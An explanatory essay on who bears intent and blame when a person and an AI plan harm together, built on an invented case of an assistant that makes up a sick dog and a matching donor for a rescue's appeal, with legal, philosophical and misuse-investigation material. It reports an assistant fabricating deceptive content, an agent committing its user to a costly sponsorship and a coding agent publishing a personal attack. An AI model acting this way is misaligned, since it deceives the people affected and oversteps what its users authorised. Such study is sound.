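# Whose intent? Attributing purpose and responsibility when a person and an AI plan harm together

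## What is being asked when a person and an AI have made a plan together?

People use AI models to work out plans, and some of those plans end in a crime or an injury. Police, courts and the companies that run the models then have to decide whose plan it was. The law has long dealt with two people who plot together, but no court can convict an AI system, even though it can supply ideas, wording and, increasingly, actions.

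Almost every such case involves four parties. The user gives the model instructions. The model answers or acts, and people call it an agent when it carries out several steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. The developer built the model, and the deployer put it to work in a product or a task. One firm can be both developer and deployer, and someone who sets up an agent at home is both deployer and user.

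### An invented case

Dana runs a small dog rescue that is behind on its rent. She asks the AI assistant on a fundraising website how to raise $15,000 in a month. The assistant advises her to build the appeal around one animal. Dana replies that none of her dogs is ill at the moment. The assistant offers a "representative" dog, Biscuit, who needs an operation. Dana asks for more urgency, and the assistant adds a surgery date and, two turns later, a donor who will match every gift. Dana asks whether the donor needs a name. By the twelfth turn she has a web page, a schedule of emails and a set of thank-you notes, all based on a dog and a donor that do not exist.

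The same campaign wording could have come about in several ways. Dana may have meant to deceive donors from the start and let the assistant write what she preferred not to type herself. She may have wanted only rent money, assumed Biscuit was a placeholder until a real case came in, and never reread the page. Perhaps she began honestly, realized what was happening when the matching donor appeared, and went on anyway. Or the website's owner may have instructed the assistant to push for larger donations in every reply, so that some of the pressure to invent came from a company Dana never spoke to.

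Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that in peer review and journalism, a person may write every sentence while the AI shapes the direction, or the AI may write most of the text while carrying out the person's existing plan. The point applies even more strongly to fraud, because a fraudster has a reason to keep the purpose out of the text.

The question can be divided into four: who set the goal, who chose the means, who knew that the plan was harmful, and who carried it out. Dana set the goal, which was innocent as she stated it. The assistant proposed Biscuit and the donor, though Dana's request for urgency prompted part of that. It is unclear what she knew. Whoever published the page carried out the plan, and that could be Dana or, on a site that lets its assistant publish, the assistant.

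The answers may identify different parties, and they affect one another. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe for the view that anyone who takes a means to a chosen end intends the means as well. If Dana knew that Biscuit was a lie and used him, she cannot say that she intended only to pay the rent, even though the assistant came up with him.

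### Grades of mental state

Criminal law grades a person's state of mind more finely than a yes-or-no question like "Who knew?" allows. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from the American Law Institute that many US states have drawn on, defines four culpable mental states. *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 U.S. Supreme Court decision on sentencing, lists them from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness, and negligence. A volunteer who posts Dana's appeal could have any of the four.

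- Purpose means that the result is the person's conscious object. The volunteer posts the appeal in order to get strangers' money with a lie.
- Knowledge means awareness that the result is practically certain, whatever the person would prefer. The volunteer posts it as a favor, gains nothing and feels sorry for the donors, but knows there is no dog.
- Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The volunteer has heard that Dana's last appeal was fiction, suspects that this one is too, and posts it without asking.
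- Negligence requires no awareness of the risk, only that the person should have had it and that missing it was a gross lapse. The volunteer spent all week at the shelter, saw no sick dog, and never wondered.

As The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* summarizes it, Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion in *Borden* draws the main line between the upper two grades of culpability, purpose and knowledge, and the lower two, recklessness and negligence. The upper two involve a deliberate choice in full awareness of the harm, while the lower two involve too little concern about a risk.

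Three further rules in the code matter for plans made with a model. First, the code applies the grades separately to each material element of an offense. Dana could act purposely in getting the money but only negligently about the falsehood, and a charge that required her to know of the falsehood would fail. Second, a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable is treated as knowing it, unless she actually believes the opposite. A user who is aware that the model has very probably written something false, and chooses not to look, can therefore count as knowing it. Third, where a statute specifies no mental state, recklessness is enough.

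The code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation. A model is neither, and whether it can have intentions in some other sense is a separate question. The developer and the deployer can be placed on the scale of culpability, which Hilbert explains with dice. A firm that makes a die with the same number on every face knows how it will land. A firm that makes a fair die has chosen the spread of results but no particular throw. Its purpose covers the design, but it is at most reckless or negligent towards any one harmful throw, depending on what it could foresee. The same reasoning applies to a language model, which is like a die with an enormous number of sides.

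Hilbert also argues that the chain of human intention behind an AI output never breaks, because people choose the training objective, the data, the product and the prompt. This correctly describes how companies build models, but tracing an output back to a decision to train a helpful assistant doesn't show that anyone at the developer wanted Biscuit.

### Cause, contribution, blame and liability

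Contributing to a harm means supplying something that went into it, but causing it in the legal sense takes more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a two-part test that dominates English and American law. The first part is whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's act. The second, "proximate cause", is whether the link between act and harm is close enough, and courts reject links that are too remote, freakish or coincidental. Several people can each be a cause of the same harm, and being only one of them is ordinarily no defense.

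The but-for test is hard to apply to ideas. In the encyclopedia's example, a defendant destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. A court would have to guess whether anyone would have thrown the preserver in time and far enough. It would also have to guess whether Dana would have invented a sick dog without the assistant. She might well have, since appeals for sick animals are common. If so, the assistant contributed the idea, but the claim that it caused the donors' loss is weak.

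A later human act can also break the chain of causation if the person is a responsible agent, acts freely and with serious fault, and has a motive that the earlier party did not supply. If Dana published the page knowing the truth, the developer would say that her choice broke the chain, and she would answer that the assistant talked her into it. The rule fits the reverse situation badly. When a model picks the harmful means after a user's request, no responsible human has intervened, so the user cannot simply point to the model's choice as the break.

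Blame is a judgment of fault, and depends on what someone wanted, knew or should have noticed. Liability is a legal consequence, such as a conviction or an order to pay. The two often go together, but not always. The *Model Penal Code* provides for some offenses that require no mental state, and civil law holds some defendants strictly liable however careful they were. People can also be blamed when no harm results. If Dana knowingly publishes the campaign and nobody donates, she has caused donors no loss, but most people would still blame her.

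### Three patterns

Plans follow three patterns, depending on who supplies the goal and who supplies the means. In a user-directed plan, the user supplies the goal and the harmful means, and the model helps with the plan or carries it out. In a plan with model-chosen means, the user supplies an innocent goal and the model picks a harmful way to reach it. In a model-originated plan, the model supplies both, and the user adopts the plan or merely triggers it.

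*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a real case, taken from the *New York Times*, in which an AI chose the means and no fraud was involved. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's terms, the user controlled the "what" and the agent controlled the "how".

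Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, based an experiment on almost exactly these patterns. About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one version of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells the AI to take the money from the accounts. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly". In the last, he only mentions his political hopes, and the AI decides by itself to gather money and influence. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

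| Pattern | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame on user | Blame on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-directed | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Model-chosen means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Model-originated | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

*Mean ratings from Carro and Lagnado, rounded.*

The ratings depended on who chose the means. Once the AI had chosen hacking, whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference to the causal ratings. Participants also distinguished cause from blame, rating an AI that followed orders at 62 as a cause and 47 for blame. In a further experiment, the researchers added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Ratings of the user who had asked only for money fell, although participants did not have to divide a fixed total among the parties. A defendant may therefore look less responsible simply because the account includes another party.

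These are lay intuitions about a story whose narrator states who chose what. Dana's donors would have no such narrator. The story also describes the AI as having taken "the initiative", as a person would, which probably raised its scores. The experiment did not test the kind of AI-originated plan that matters most in a conversation, where the user hears the plan and agrees to it.

A whole incident seldom fits one pattern. Yao recounts a case from February 2026 in which a coding agent, allowed to fix bugs and blog about its work, reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The operator had set a lawful goal and not reviewed the post. Yao advises classifying the harmful step and leaving the whole incident unlabeled. For Dana, that means judging Biscuit, the surgery date and the matching donor separately.

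The distinction between plans the user directs and means the model chooses is the least reliable, because a user who wants harmful means has a reason not to mention them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people report ten die rolls, with more pay for higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program. About 75% of them asked for honest reports when they had to specify what it should report for each roll, but only about 15% did when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a separate test, people who instructed an agent in ordinary language asked it to cheat in roughly a quarter of cases, far less often than with the dial, so a chat window does not by itself produce the effect. Still, a harmless-sounding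 goal is weak evidence that the user intended no harm.

### What the record holds, and what it is for

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from the trace, the record of the collaboration. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a full activity log contains the deployer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the user's prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its replies and actions, and details such as times and identifiers. Records of tool use also show what the agent tried to do and what the tools returned. Yao would also record approvals and the permissions in force.

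Yao proposes four questions that a court can ask about such a log. Did a human set an overall objective? Does a chain of steps connect that objective to the harmful one? Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions? Did it cross a high-risk line, such as a large payment, without confirmation? These cover goal, means and execution well, but Yao deliberately leaves out what the user knew, regarding the search for mental states in the user or the model as futile. That is defensible for civil claims about careless design, but a criminal court trying an offense that requires purpose or knowledge has to consider the user's mental state. Dana's log would show who first typed "Biscuit", but not whether she took Biscuit for a placeholder.

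How much this gap matters depends on why someone is asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which criminal law gives people who culpably cause harm the punishment they deserve (retributive justice), while the civil law of injuries makes them repair the loss (corrective justice). On a rival view, common among legal economists, both exist to discourage future harm, and for that purpose it may be enough to treat anything that made the harm more likely as a cause.

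A prosecutor has the most to prove, because convicting Dana requires showing her state of mind on each element of the offense beyond reasonable doubt. The four stories about her would lead to different verdicts. Donors who want their money back can often succeed with less proof, since carelessness may be enough and a court can divide liability among Dana, the website and the developer. Some compensation schemes require even less. Hilbert cites the US vaccine injury fund, where roughly 60% of awards come from settlements that don't determine whether a vaccine caused the injury.

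Prevention requires different facts. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in a system's training and instructions, in its tools and surroundings, and in its errors of understanding or decision. They use that last category without assuming the system has a human-like mind. In Dana's case, the useful facts are that the assistant invented a patient after Dana said "none of my dogs is ill", what instructions the website had given it about donations, and whether the same version does this for other shelters. An engineer can establish these facts and fix the problem without deciding whether Dana is a fraud.

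## Can a model intend anything, and can it share an intention with a user?

An engineer who reads Dana's log might report that the assistant invented Biscuit because it was trying to please her. This could be literally true, which would make the assistant a second planner with its own aim, or it could be shorthand for how the program behaves. Philosophers disagree about which reading is right, and some lawyers think courts don't need the answer.

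### Does intention need a mind?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have them. If they are right, the assistant did not lie about Biscuit, but produced text that Dana and her donors could read as a claim about a dog.

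The way developers build models gives this view some support. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its developers first train it to predict existing text, then to produce replies that raters prefer. A request for a moving appeal is likely to be followed by text about a sick animal, so one can explain Biscuit without attributing an aim to the model. Models also contradict themselves easily, which would be odd if they held beliefs, let alone plans.

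Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that learning to predict text can involve learning about the world that text describes. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second program to identify, from the model's internal activity, whether each square was black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7%, which suggests that the model had formed some representation of the board.

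Having a representation is not enough for having an intention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model's text may refer to things in the world without the model referring to them on purpose. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that beliefs, desires and intentions require stable dispositions to act as well as representations. They find the evidence for such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. In one set of bargaining games, for example, GPT-4 asked for a smaller share as the responder if it had earlier played the proposer.

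A rival view, interpretationism, is associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson and doesn't require any particular process inside the system. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes its definition from Goldstein and Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. People judge one another in much the same way, concluding that a neighbor has gone out to buy milk without examining her brain. If one supposes that the assistant aims to satisfy Dana, one can predict that it will respond to a request for urgency by producing a surgery date.

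Other suppositions about the assistant's goals and beliefs predict the same behavior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper on testing lie detectors for models, contrasts models with animals. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can work out from its behavior what it believes about an unattended plate. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. An assistant that aims to please Dana and thinks Biscuit is a placeholder would write the same page as one that aims to raise money and expects donors to believe Biscuit is real.

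It is also unclear what would have the intention. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes models as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. On that account, whatever aimed at a better appeal existed only in Dana's conversation, while the same model was also answering other people. Punishing "the model" would then not punish whatever had the intention, if anything did.

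### Law without a finding of intent

Much of the law makes liability depend on what someone intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that if AI programs have no intentions, people could escape liability by having a program do the work. They therefore treat AI programs as agents that create risks on behalf of people, and they want the law to judge those people by objective standards.

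They propose two methods that the law already uses elsewhere. Under the first, a court would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second measures conduct against an external standard. Where a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, the court would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care. Contract law similarly interprets a party's words by what they reasonably conveyed, whatever the party privately meant.

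Ayres and Balkin's justification concerns liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that he understood their threatening character. Without that requirement, people might keep lawful opinions to themselves for fear of making a mistake. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the protection to it. Dana keeps the protection because she is a human being who chose her prompts and decided whether to publish. The website's owner would have to show reasonable safeguards against invented patients.

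This answer works well for donors who want their money back, but less well in a criminal trial, and the essay applies it in detail only to defamation and copyright. Tort law already treats a person who knows that a result is substantially certain as having desired it, but foreseeability is a much weaker requirement. A human volunteer who merely could have foreseen that donors would be deceived would be negligent, whereas the presumption would treat the assistant as intending the deception. That isn't unfair to the assistant, but it would be unfair to Dana if a court then used the ascribed intention as evidence of her own.

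### A test one can calculate

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) represent a situation using variables, equations for how they affect one another, and probabilities for whatever the agent is unsure of. They add a utility function, which assigns each complete outcome a number for how good it is for the agent.

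Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The full definition has two steps:

- An agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes if, with those outcomes fixed as *a* would have left them, some alternative is at least as good for the agent. The set must belong to, or be, a smallest set for which this holds, which keeps out side effects.
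- The agent intends to bring about a particular result if it intends to affect that outcome, considers the result possible, and expects no higher utility from any other result it considers possible.

Blameworthiness has a separate definition. It depends on how much more likely the action made the harm, with a reduction if the alternative would have been costly:

difference = max(0, probability of harm under *a* − probability of harm under *b*)

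degree of blameworthiness = difference × (N − extra cost of *b*) / N

The extra cost is zero if *b* costs no more than *a*. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight. If there are several alternatives, the highest result counts. The cost term covers cases such as Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people would blame Bob, even though his choice fully determined whether Tom died.

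### Biscuit in numbers

Suppose Dana says that none of her dogs is ill, and the assistant can either invent Biscuit or draft a plain appeal for the rent. The harm is that the page deceives donors. The probability of that harm is 0.6 if the assistant invents Biscuit, because Dana may notice and delete him, and 0.1 if it drafts the rent appeal, because she may add a sick dog herself. If the two replies have the same cost, inventing Biscuit has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the rent appeal costs 2 units more and N is 10, the degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.5 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

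To test for intention, we have to give the assistant a goal. Suppose Dana's approval is worth 10 units, nothing else has value, and the costs are equal. She approves of Biscuit with probability 0.8 and of the rent appeal with probability 0.3.

| Outcome fixed as Biscuit would leave it | Utility of Biscuit | Utility of rent appeal | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | – |
| Deception of donors | 8 | 3 | No |
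| Dana's approval | 8 | 8 | Yes |

Guaranteeing the deception gives the assistant no reason to switch, so it did not intend the deception. Its degree of blameworthiness for the harm is 0.5, even though the harm was only a side effect.

Now suppose that the website's owner has set the assistant to maximize donations, and that money comes in only if the page deceives donors. A successful appeal is again worth 10. Biscuit has a utility of 6 and the rent appeal 1. If the deception were held at its level under Biscuit whichever appeal the assistant chose, the rent appeal would also have a utility of 6. The assistant therefore intends the deception, as a means to the money. Its degree of blameworthiness is still 0.5, because the probabilities of harm have not changed. Whether the assistant intends the deception depends on its goal, which observers of a real model do not know.

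Someone can also intend harm without being blameworthy for it. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith while a man called Black stands ready to make him do it if he hesitates. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones made no difference to the chance of death, so his degree of blameworthiness is zero even though he meant to kill. This result is counterintuitive, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept it and doubt that anyone could be so certain in practice. A developer could make the same argument by saying that any rival's assistant would have suggested a sick dog too.

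Pairs and groups raise the same difficulty. If Dana would have invented a dog without the assistant, and the assistant would have invented one whatever she typed, each scores close to zero for blameworthiness when judged alone. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) address this by working out the group's blameworthiness first and then dividing it among the members.

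The result also depends on whose probabilities the person doing the calculation uses and how finely they divide the events. If a doctor thought a drug was safe because he had not read the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not excuse him. They would use the probabilities he should have had. This makes the formula usable for a developer, whatever one thinks about a model's mind. The division of events matters in a version of the trolley problem where a runaway trolley stops only because it hits a man on a side track. If "hit" and "killed" are separate variables, the formula implies that whoever diverted the trolley intended to hit him but not to kill him. If they are one variable, it implies that the person intended his death. A defense lawyer would therefore treat "the story moved donors" and "donors believed something false" as separate events, while a prosecutor would treat them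 as one.

### Trying the test on a real model

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found two faults in the 2018 definition. The definition can count an agent as intending something it cannot influence, and as not intending the thing it acted for. In their example, a video recommender does best when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, but does not intend the user to watch because of the videos it picked.

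Their revised definition compares particular results in particular circumstances. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, the definition covers purpose but not knowledge. A court could still convict Bob of an offense that requires only knowledge.

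An observer usually cannot see an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral definition of intention, which tests whether the agent changes course when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this matches the definition based on beliefs and utilities if the agent makes the best choice under every such guarantee and changes course only when doing so is strictly better. One example is a program that plays a video game about collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change course and passed the test.

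The team then applied the test to GPT-4. A user with a suspected heart attack asked it about chewing aspirin, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user said an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change meant that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. When it was instructed to make a user say "banana", it kept steering the conversation after the user said "apple" and stopped once the user said "banana".

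In the last trial, GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings, and the replies alone don't show which is right. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with an explosive until the user named it, in which case the teaching was unintended. Or it understood all along, and the new sentence led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

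These were single exchanges, and the researchers themselves judged whether two replies differed in meaning. The exchanges show how to run the test but are weak evidence about how models behave in general. An engineer could run it on Dana's log by adding a line in which someone has already pledged the $15,000. If the assistant then leaves Biscuit out, the money was probably part of the reason it included him. The engineer would still have to check that the new line had not made the assistant more cautious for some other reason.

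### Planning together

Even two people with the same goal do not necessarily act together. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes what else is required in his account of "shared cooperative activity", from which Yao lists five conditions. Dana and the assistant meet some of these conditions better than others.

- Each party intends that they do the activity together. Dana wants an appeal and wants the assistant's help with it, though she may think of this as using a website. The assistant meets the condition only if predictable, goal-like behavior is enough for intention.
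- Their plans interlock, so that each intends to reach the goal by way of the other's part. The assistant writes emails for Dana to send, and she relies on getting them. The parts fit, but only Dana clearly plans around the other.
- Each responds to the other. This is the easiest condition for a chat assistant to imitate. Dana asks for urgency and a surgery date appears.
- Each stays committed for as long as the other does. The assistant goes on for as long as Dana types, and would drop the appeal at once if she asked for a soup recipe. An agent with a standing task persists better, but it may also carry on after its user has lost interest.
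- All of this is common knowledge between them. Here the collaboration fails on Dana's side as well. If she took Biscuit for a placeholder, she did not know what plan she was part of.

Yao concludes that current AI systems create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They form no intentions about what "we" will do, hold no normative commitments, and cannot take part in common knowledge. Users mistake this illusion for shared activity, so they trust the system as they would a partner and check it less. Yao uses the five conditions to find the step at which a joint plan broke down, and bases rules of civil liability on that finding.

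The best reply comes from Bratman's own *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), which offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary. He allows that different psychological mechanisms may play the same role, and that the more complicated intentions may be no more than dispositions to track and respond to the other person. He also doesn't require the parties to have obligations to each other, since the members of a string quartet could all deny having any and still play together. *Deflating Deflationism*, a 2025 paper on whether models have minds, adds that everyday talk gives some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to models, if those states are understood undemandingly, though evidence can overturn it. Together, these points suggest that a model could share an intention without having a human kind of mind.

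The reply refutes the claim that no model could ever share an intention with a user, but it does not show that Dana's assistant did. Something must still fill the role that Bratman's conditions describe, and in his theory that is planning governed by consistency, stability and a fit between means and ends. Responsiveness is not enough, since strangers on a crowded sidewalk constantly adjust to one another without walking together. According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, Bratman's 1992 account also included a commitment to mutual support, which Yao's list omits. The assistant gives Dana plenty of support, but she has no matching commitment to help it. Long-running agents that keep a plan and revise it with their users are better candidates for shared intention than the assistant in a twelve-turn chat.

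Even if a user and a model shared an intention, that would not settle who wanted the harm. In Bratman's account, people can join in an activity for different reasons. Dana and the assistant could share an intention to publish an appeal without sharing one to deceive donors.

### If the intention is only functional

A court or an engineer may find it useful to say that a model acted for a purpose without deciding whether it has a mind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates this question of attribution from status (whether something is a legal person) and governance (liability, regulation and insurance). A court could attribute an aim to Dana's assistant to decide what its developer or the website is responsible for,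 without giving the assistant rights or putting it on trial.

Attributing such an intention to the assistant helps explain and predict what it does. If the assistant invents patients when a shelter needs money and stops once the shelter has the money, an investigator has learned why it invented Biscuit and can expect it to invent another patient for the next shelter that is behind on its rent. From then on, the developer can foresee this too.

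Passing the behavioral test shows that an outcome explains the assistant's choice. This does not make the assistant guilty, because it could pass without understanding that deceiving donors was wrong or being able to answer for having done so. The program that learned to collect coins also passes, and nobody would hold it responsible for pursuing them. If Dana knew that there was no dog, the assistant's aim does not excuse her, whether the assistant was a partner, a tool or something in between.

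## How do investigators work out what a user of an AI meant to do?

An investigator has to use what Dana typed, what she changed and what she did next to infer whether she thought Biscuit was a placeholder. AI developers employ the people with the most practice at this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both have teams that look for misuse and publish some of the cases they find.

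### From a flagged account to a named group

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity to see what the user was doing and how, and identify who was behind it when the evidence allows. The company bans the accounts, improves its safeguards, and shares what it has learned with governments and other firms.

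Who the user is and what the user wants are separate questions, but investigators often use the answer to one as evidence about the other. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes accounts that drafted emails, supposedly from a Hong Kong consulting firm, inviting American officials and policy analysts to give paid consultations. Yet the users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China and mostly worked mainland business hours. These details concern location, but they also made the invitations more suspicious, because a firm that lies about where it is may also be lying about what it wants. OpenAI concluded that the emails resembled a foreign intelligence approach and indicated a "possible intention" to recruit, but acknowledged that some of the requests looked like plausible recruitment drafting. Investigators can also misidentify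 the user, since someone using stolen credentials appears under another customer's name.

A company needs far less evidence to ban an account than a court needs to convict its owner. It only has to decide that the user broke its terms. A ban doesn't establish what the user meant to do, because the broken term may have nothing to do with harm. For example, Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and often bans people for getting around that restriction.

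The same is true of the risk scores that some teams use. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They gave each user a score from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They add these parts, whereas traditional cyber risk formulas multiply them. One reason is that a novice experimenting with a coding tool may accidentally produce a working attack program. If each part ran from 0 to 10 and the novice scored 0, 9 and 8, multiplying would give 0 and adding would give 17. A developer improving its safeguards has good reason to look at this case. But because someone who meant no harm can get a high score, a prosecutor could not use the score as evidence of intent.

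### Kinds of evidence

The most useful evidence is often what users wrote to someone they had little reason to deceive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find suppliers and request quotes for goods with both civilian and military uses. The emails to suppliers presented the buyer as an unnamed research organization. But in briefings to the bureau's director, also written with Claude, the manager cited the European trade controls, acknowledged that direct supply was blocked, and described a route through a third country as a way around the controls.

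In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, the briefings are strong evidence that the manager knew about the restrictions and had the purpose of evading them. They are weaker evidence of what the goods were for, and Anthropic could not confirm whether the final customers for some orders belonged to the Russian government or defense industry.

Users can also reveal what they know by asking to remove a safeguard. In Mali, a Claude subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used the model to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain records. One component, which wrote an intelligence file on any phone number, originally included a warrant check. The user asked for the check to be removed, and the component then ran with it off by default.

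If a system never had a check, its builder might not have known the law. A request to remove an existing check rules out that explanation. The request does not show whether the consultant wanted unlawful searches, which would be purpose, or merely built what the client had ordered, which would be knowledge. It also does not show why an intelligence officer would later type in a particular number.

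The choice of target can narrow down what a general-purpose tool is for. A user in China built a suite of about 16 software modules for planning how to jam an opponent's radar and suppress its air defenses. The modules alone could have been an academic exercise or a product for export. Partway through, the user changed the simulation's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, missile batteries and major air bases. Anthropic also found links to Chinese military research institutions. The new scenario is good evidence that the user wanted to model an attack on Taiwan, but poor evidence that anyone had decided to carry one out, because armed forces plan for many wars they never start.

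Some users tell the AI what they do. OpenAI banned a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. In isolated cases, its workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". People asking about taxes want a correct answer, so they have little reason to lie about their job. Still, an occupation doesn't show which messages a worker sent to victims or who devised the scheme. The network's daily reports are better evidence on those points. They listed each target with the staff assigned to him and a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment.

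A user's actions after a refusal can also help show what they meant to do. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the draft plan's six themes and mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI then found on several websites alongside memes attacking Takaichi.

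The campaign appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. If so, the user wanted it regardless of the model's response, and nobody could argue that the response had persuaded the user to do it. The case also shows that a refused request can still leave evidence, since the user had already described the plan in detail.

A warning from the model can help show what a user knew. In a case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. That user could no longer say they had assumed the claims were checked. Dana's log contains no such warning. If the assistant had written "Biscuit is a placeholder, so replace him before publishing", her next message would have been better evidence of what she knew than everything she had typed before.

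Concealment is common in these cases, but how much it reveals about a user's intent depends on whom the user was hiding from. Many users disguised their location from Anthropic, which anyone must do to use Claude in a country where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Hiding from a regulator or a victim reveals more. One China-based studio used Claude to run invented characters on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. It told the characters never to admit that they were automated, which is hard to explain unless the studio wanted to deceive its customers.

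### Why one request shows so little

Anthropic found the Russian procurement case hard to detect because each request seemed mundane. Companies ask for quotes and look up suppliers every day. Such a request fits many purposes, and reading it more closely doesn't show which one the user had, because that information is outside the request.

Several features of an account can together be strong evidence of intent, even if none would justify an accusation by itself. Suppose that one in 1,000 accounts asking for supplier quotes belongs to someone evading sanctions, and that evaders are 20 times as likely as honest buyers to ask about shipping through a third country. An account that asks about this has only about a 2% chance of belonging to an evader, because honest buyers are far more numerous. If the account has a second feature that is equally strong evidence, the chance rises to about 29%.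 A third raises it to about 89%.

The calculation assumes that the features are independent, meaning that among honest buyers, and among evaders, having one doesn't make another more likely. Investigators can easily assume this when it isn't true. A student in a country without access to Claude may use a foreign server, an anonymous email address and a reseller, all to get access. Investigators who count these as three separate clues will overestimate the chance that the student is a spy.

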